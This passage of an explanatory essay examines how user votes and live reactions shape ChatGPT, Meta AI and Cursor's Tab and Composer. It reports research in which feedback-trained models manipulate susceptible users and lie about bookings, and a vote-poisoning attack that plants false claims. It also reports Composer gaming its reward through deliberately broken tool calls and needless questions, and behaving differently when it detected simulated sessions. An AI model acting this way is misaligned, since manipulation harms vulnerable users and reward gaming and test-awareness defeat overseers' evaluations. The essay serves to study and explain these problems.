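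If 10,000 people used a model like this and it gave harmful advice to all 200 who were susceptible, it would still behave well in 98% of conversations. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would expect to find two bad ones and have a 13% chance of finding none. The average rating would be higher than before, since the susceptible users liked the advice. Standard tests wouldn't help much either. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored the same as before training.

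The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, though, it led the model to replace lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk users out of making one, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

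All of this happened in simulations that the researchers had designed to include exploitable users. The conversations were short, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The study shows that targeting can emerge unintentionally, but not how often it does in a real product. Experiments with real users would be informative but hard to justify, because the model might exploit real people.

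After releasing its next model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These percentages are small, but with 800 million weekly users they would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. None of this shows that training on votes caused the crises, and some people would have had one anyway.

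Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology casts doubt on daily return as a measure of success. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more to begin with, but a company that counts every return visit as a success would still be counting visits from people who are doing badly.

### Votes as a means of sabotage

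The users in Williams and colleagues' simulation voted for what they liked. A saboteur can instead vote for a claim they want the model to repeat to other people. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments could only write prompts and vote on the model's replies, like any other user. They got the model to sometimes produce a false statement and voted for that statement when it appeared.

The researchers used two small open models with about 7 billion parameters and reported results mainly for one of them. In the standard set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, or 10%, and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. In multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the attacker's method. For false financial news, the rate rose from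 34% to 81%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

Diluting the false votes didn't help much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Their explanation is that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes are about other subjects and don't counteract them. If that holds at a larger scale, a huge user base offers less protection than one might expect. But a service like ChatGPT could collect far more than 10,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with 100 false votes among 100 million.

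The attack was also much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In the standard set-up, it generally reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of its open answers. Insecure code was the worrying exception, appearing in 60% of open answers after the standard attack. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing bad behaviour than to teach it a new fact. With a second training method, they report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. They call these effects comparable, which seems to overstate them.

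The simulation also left out the safeguards that a commercial provider might have. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about the weakness and called for better checking of feedback, but didn't test specific defences. Several follow from how the attack works:

- The developer can limit how many votes from one account count towards training on any subject. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to get 200 votes in.
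- It can ignore votes on replies whose wording the user largely dictated. This would also discard some honest votes, for example from people playing word games.
- It can score facts and code separately, so that popularity can't make up for a false claim or a security flaw.
- It can compare the old and new models' open answers before release, especially on subjects that suddenly attracted many similar votes.

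Limits on accounts don't reduce flattery, because the votes that reward it come from millions of real people. A separate score for accuracy could help with both problems if given enough weight. OpenAI's primary reward seems to have had a similar effect until the April update weakened it.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had withdrawn the April update because people found it too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend.

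*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analysed posts in a large Reddit forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 12.2% of posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, 11.3% objected to the removal of GPT-4o or a loss of control, and 7.6% were about missing conversations. Some posts fell into more than one group. About 30% of the 1,332 posts in these groups involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. In one angry post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. The post got 10,000 upvotes.

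Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; some did both. Many protesters also objected to having no say in its removal. Posts that described the removal as coercion were more likely to discuss users' rights, and Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. This evidence can't establish that, since people who were already angry may have used stronger language about everything. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four posts each.

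The protest still worked, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about the qualities they liked in GPT-4o, in a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He later said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025: *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

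A protest is also feedback, but there is no set rule for combining it with the views of other users. The company decides how much a hashtag counts, and people who post often, pay for the service or write movingly have more influence than those who quietly prefer the new model. That isn't necessarily wrong, because the protesters had more at stake than someone who uses ChatGPT to convert recipes, and a simple vote would have counted them equally.

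The conditions for using the restored GPT-4o changed in autumn 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. This let a safer model take over the conversations in which flattery could do the most harm, which were presumably also the ones for which many protesters wanted GPT-4o.

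On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had built their own versions.

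Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but not necessarily the version that people missed. Wu notes that on 17 February the company removed the version that matched the later ChatGPT model. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

### Letting each person choose

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI had already said that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million people. After the August protest, the company planned to make GPT-5 warmer but less polarising than GPT-4o, and to give each user their own settings as the long-term solution, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. By late 2025 people could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed.

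This is a sensible answer to differences in taste. ChatGPT's conversations are mostly private, so one person's friendly assistant doesn't bother someone who wants a brisk one. A setting, such as one for less enthusiasm, also shows what a user wants more clearly than a thumbs-up, which might mean that they liked the tone, the facts or the compliment.

Personalisation helps people less when their preferences conflict with their interests. Someone in the middle of a delusion may choose the warmest setting and be the person it harms most. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model on each user's feedback would make targeted manipulation worse. A fixed menu of styles is safer because staff can test every style before anyone uses it. Every style also needs to meet a minimum standard of honesty, so that a friendly assistant still tells users when their business plan is weak.

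Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley warned staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT warmer, whether or not warmth was good for the people who asked for it.

### What the companies disclose in late 2026

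OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes in some detail how its models should behave, has long discouraged sycophancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed a new edition in November and found it similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. A month earlier, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that the company was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. It is hard to tell how well this has worked. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the chatbot as sycophantic as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but that is too few to settle the question, especially if the flattery depends on who is asking.

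The role of votes in training is much harder to find out. In its 2025 accounts, OpenAI confirmed that it used them as a reward, but didn't give their weight or mention a limit on one person's influence. It wrote in its retirement notice for GPT-4o that user feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That could mean the company trained them on votes, or that staff read the complaints and asked for a warmer style. Meta's weights of 0.1 and 0.3 come from an experiment and may not match those used for its current assistant. X, by comparison, publishes how much a like or a reply counts in its feed.

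Besides the weights, outsiders would need results for different groups of users, especially the most vulnerable, because the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulation depended on who was talking to the model. OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and emotional attachment help, but they don't show whether a change that raised the average vote made those users' conversations worse.

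## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on live user reactions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, learns from what programmers do as they work, such as accepting a suggested line or deleting it an hour later. This implicit feedback is much more plentiful than the feedback ChatGPT and Meta AI learned from, which came from buttons that people rarely press. The company, also called Cursor, had enough of it that it could update a model several times a day.

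Cursor retrained two systems on users' live reactions. Tab suggests the next edit while someone is typing, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks, such as fixing a bug. Nearly all the published figures come from the company itself.

### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its suggestion, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that too many wrong suggestions distract people. A better model can't fully solve this, because the code sometimes doesn't show what the programmer will do next.

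GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate small model as a filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that this model scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a probability *p* of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

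0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so Tab does better to withhold it. The model only has to learn which suggestions earn a positive reward on average, without being given these probabilities.

The 25% threshold is a judgement about people's time, because at that level one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Someone who finds interruptions maddening might prefer 50%, where it makes up for only one.

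The simple reward also favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance would earn 0.70 on average, while a 20-line function with a 40% chance would earn only 0.15, even though it would save far more typing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem at Copilot, where focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub responded by also counting how many characters people accepted and kept. Tab's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size, but Cursor hasn't published the formula.

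The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. So programmers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement if the accepted suggestions were as substantial as before, but Jackson and colleagues don't report their length or how many of them programmers later deleted.

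### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, as Cobot did, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The basic formula is

∇J = E[R(*s*, *a*) × ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers to raise J. R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action. E is an average over what the current model does.

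An update changes the model's behavior, so records of the old model no longer give the right average. Suppose half of the old model's suggestions in some situation were long functions, and programmers accepted only 10% of them. Training then cuts long functions to a tenth of the suggestions and leaves mostly good ones, which programmers would accept 40% of the time. In the old records, long functions still make up half of the suggestions and are rarely accepted, so training on those records again would push the model to drop the good ones too.

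Researchers call data from the current model "on-policy". To get it, Cursor has to release each new version to users and observe their reactions. In September 2025, releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Composer's training, simulated and real

Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands in response to a request. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, trained it further on code, then rewarded it for correct and concise solutions in such sessions.

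Developers can simulate a computer fairly easily, but simulating a user is much harder. Models can also learn tricks that work only in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that the model could sometimes detect when a session was simulated and behaved differently in it.

Cursor therefore added training on real sessions, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

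1. Collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's interactions with the current version.
2. Convert their reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate how to adjust the model's weights, and update them.
4. Test the new version for significant regressions, meaning tasks that it now does worse.
5. If the results are good, release it and start again.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in some well-known public tests. Testing lets the company reject what users have taught the model, but it protects people whose work resembles that of Cursor's engineers better than it protects, say, a biologist who writes short scripts.

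Cursor has not disclosed the exact reward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor engineers Heule and Katz, describes two measures that they use to compare versions of the software around the model. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed periods of time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages. If the user goes on to another feature, the agent probably succeeded, but if they paste in an error report, it probably didn't.

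Both measures can be wrong. A programmer may move on to another feature because they have given up on the first one, or keep code because they haven't read it. They may also delete good code when their plans change.

Quick feedback also misses problems that take longer to appear. Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is enough time for a programmer to notice that a button doesn't work. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and by then Cursor will have trained and released hundreds of newer versions. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer in future, so that users judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Users would give this kind of feedback less often, but it would be clearer.

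### What the A/B test found

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 among people who used Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All the changes are improvements, but the first two are small. The latency figure must be a relative change, and the others probably are too. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error.

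Another weakness is that the test measured much the same reactions that the training rewarded, as did OpenAI's test of the flattering ChatGPT update. Waiting time is the most independent of the three measures. But a quicker agent may have put people in a better mood, so the fall in complaints doesn't prove that the code improved.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

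Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt gets −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets 0 because its example is discarded. Discarding the example doesn't directly make broken calls more likely. But every failed attempt makes honest attempts less likely, and the probabilities have to add up to 1, so broken calls can still become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call here would then get −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for an honest attempt.

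The other trick was harder to recognise because asking questions can seem polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Programmers sometimes want this, for example after a vague request to "make this page nicer". But Cursor's reward function kept favouring more questions, however many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply.

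Cursor's engineers saw in monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it. They haven't published the new formula, but Tab's numbers can illustrate one possible fix. If Composer's reward were 0.75 for an edit that stayed, −0.25 for one that didn't and 0 for a question, it would ask a question whenever the edit had less than a 25% chance of staying. A penalty of 0.10 for each question would lower that threshold to 15%. A zero reward for doing nothing is useful in Tab, since nobody asked for a suggestion, but it would let an agent that has been given a job avoid a penalty by not doing it.

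Needless questions could even raise the share of edits that stay. Suppose Composer gets 60 easy tasks, on which 95% of its edits stay, and 40 hard ones, on which 60% stay, for an overall share of 81%. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard tasks, the share rises to 86%, although it has done less work. The A/B result for edits that stayed would therefore be more informative if Cursor had also published how often Composer made edits in the same test.

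Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when an agent isn't helping, whereas a simulated test has no users to complain. This is partly right, and the engineers did catch both tricks. But they caught the second by monitoring the edit rate, and the reward had been encouraging the behaviour even though the users were real. Users are also unlikely to complain about results they like. They would keep working code with a hidden security flaw without complaint, just as ChatGPT users gave thumbs-up votes to flattery.

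### One model for programmers who disagree

Cobot had a separate policy for each user, whereas Cursor's posts describe models trained on feedback pooled across users. These models can still treat users differently if the input shows what each user prefers. For example, Tab can learn to write long comments in code that is full of long comments. Programmers can also give the agent standing instructions.

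Other tastes don't show up in the code. Suppose half of Tab's users like suggestions for whole functions and accept 40% of them, while the other half prefer to write their own and accept 4%. If the input doesn't distinguish the two groups, the average acceptance rate is 22%, which is below the threshold, and Tab shows them to nobody. If the people who like these suggestions use Cursor three times as much as the others, the average rises to 31%, and Tab shows them to everyone, including the half who accept only 4%.

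Neither post mentions limiting heavy users' influence. People who turn off Tab in frustration have no influence, because they no longer reject anything.

Lack of data is the obstacle to giving each user a separate model like Cobot's. Jackson and colleagues report that even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that training needs very large batches, and one person could never supply enough. They are exploring a compromise, with versions for particular organisations or types of work. A bank's programmers could still be outvoted by their colleagues, but their feedback would no longer be combined with that of game developers.

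### Whose reactions count

Programmers can keep their data out of training by turning on "Privacy Mode", according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If it is off, Cursor may use their code, prompts and actions in the editor. The number of requests available for training may therefore be much smaller than Tab's daily total of 400 million.

This choice is also a form of gating, and probably not a neutral one. In 2025, Equal Experts' *Cursor* reported that Privacy Mode was automatic for Business and Enterprise accounts, while Free and Pro users had to turn it on. If that also applied to the training described here, students, hobbyists and freelancers had more say in how the models behaved than employees of large companies did, though those employees would still have received the resulting models. A habit that suits a weekend project, such as skipping tests to finish sooner, could cause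 problems in a bank's payment system.

Neither post discusses users who give false feedback on purpose. Cursor has published no per-account limit, trust score or check for coordinated accounts, though it may have defences it prefers not to describe. An attacker might open many accounts, ask for code that uses a certain insecure function, and keep every edit that contains it. Insecure code was also the most worrying result of Hillel and colleagues' experiment with one user's votes.

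However, the false signals would have to compete with billions of tokens in each cycle, and they could reinforce only code that the model already sometimes wrote. Because the cycle is short, an attacker could see within hours whether the method worked, and Cursor could release a corrected version just as quickly. CursorBench would catch a general decline in quality, but it might miss a single bad habit that appears only in rare situations.

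### Outside evidence and the move to Grok

Outside evaluations provide little evidence about the value of live feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service, but it is describing Cursor's post, not reporting a separate test. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a later model, Composer 2.5, third on its index of coding agents and second for both speed and cost per task. These results could come from the original Kimi model, the simulated training or the live feedback. To separate these effects, someone would have to compare otherwise identical models with and without the live training, and only Cursor has the data to do that.

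GitHub also uses reinforcement learning and frequent updates for a Copilot feature that, like Tab, predicts the next edit. But GitHub describes several major releases since the feature's launch, a much slower pace than a new version every few hours.

Cursor's data has since gone into larger models. In July 2026 the company released Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work with code. This use of the data differs from the five-hour cycle because a model can learn from a record of someone fixing a bug without being rewarded for pleasing them, much as LIGHT's agents learned by imitating players. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist, but Grok 4.5 has broader uses, so programmers' habits may now influence a model that other people use for other tasks.

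SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, as Cursor (2026) announced. By early November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, no longer listed Composer in its menu of models. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that the core features are unchanged and that users can still choose models from other companies. Neither Ehsan's article nor Cursor's announcement mentions the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether Grok's models now learn from programmers' reactions in the same way.
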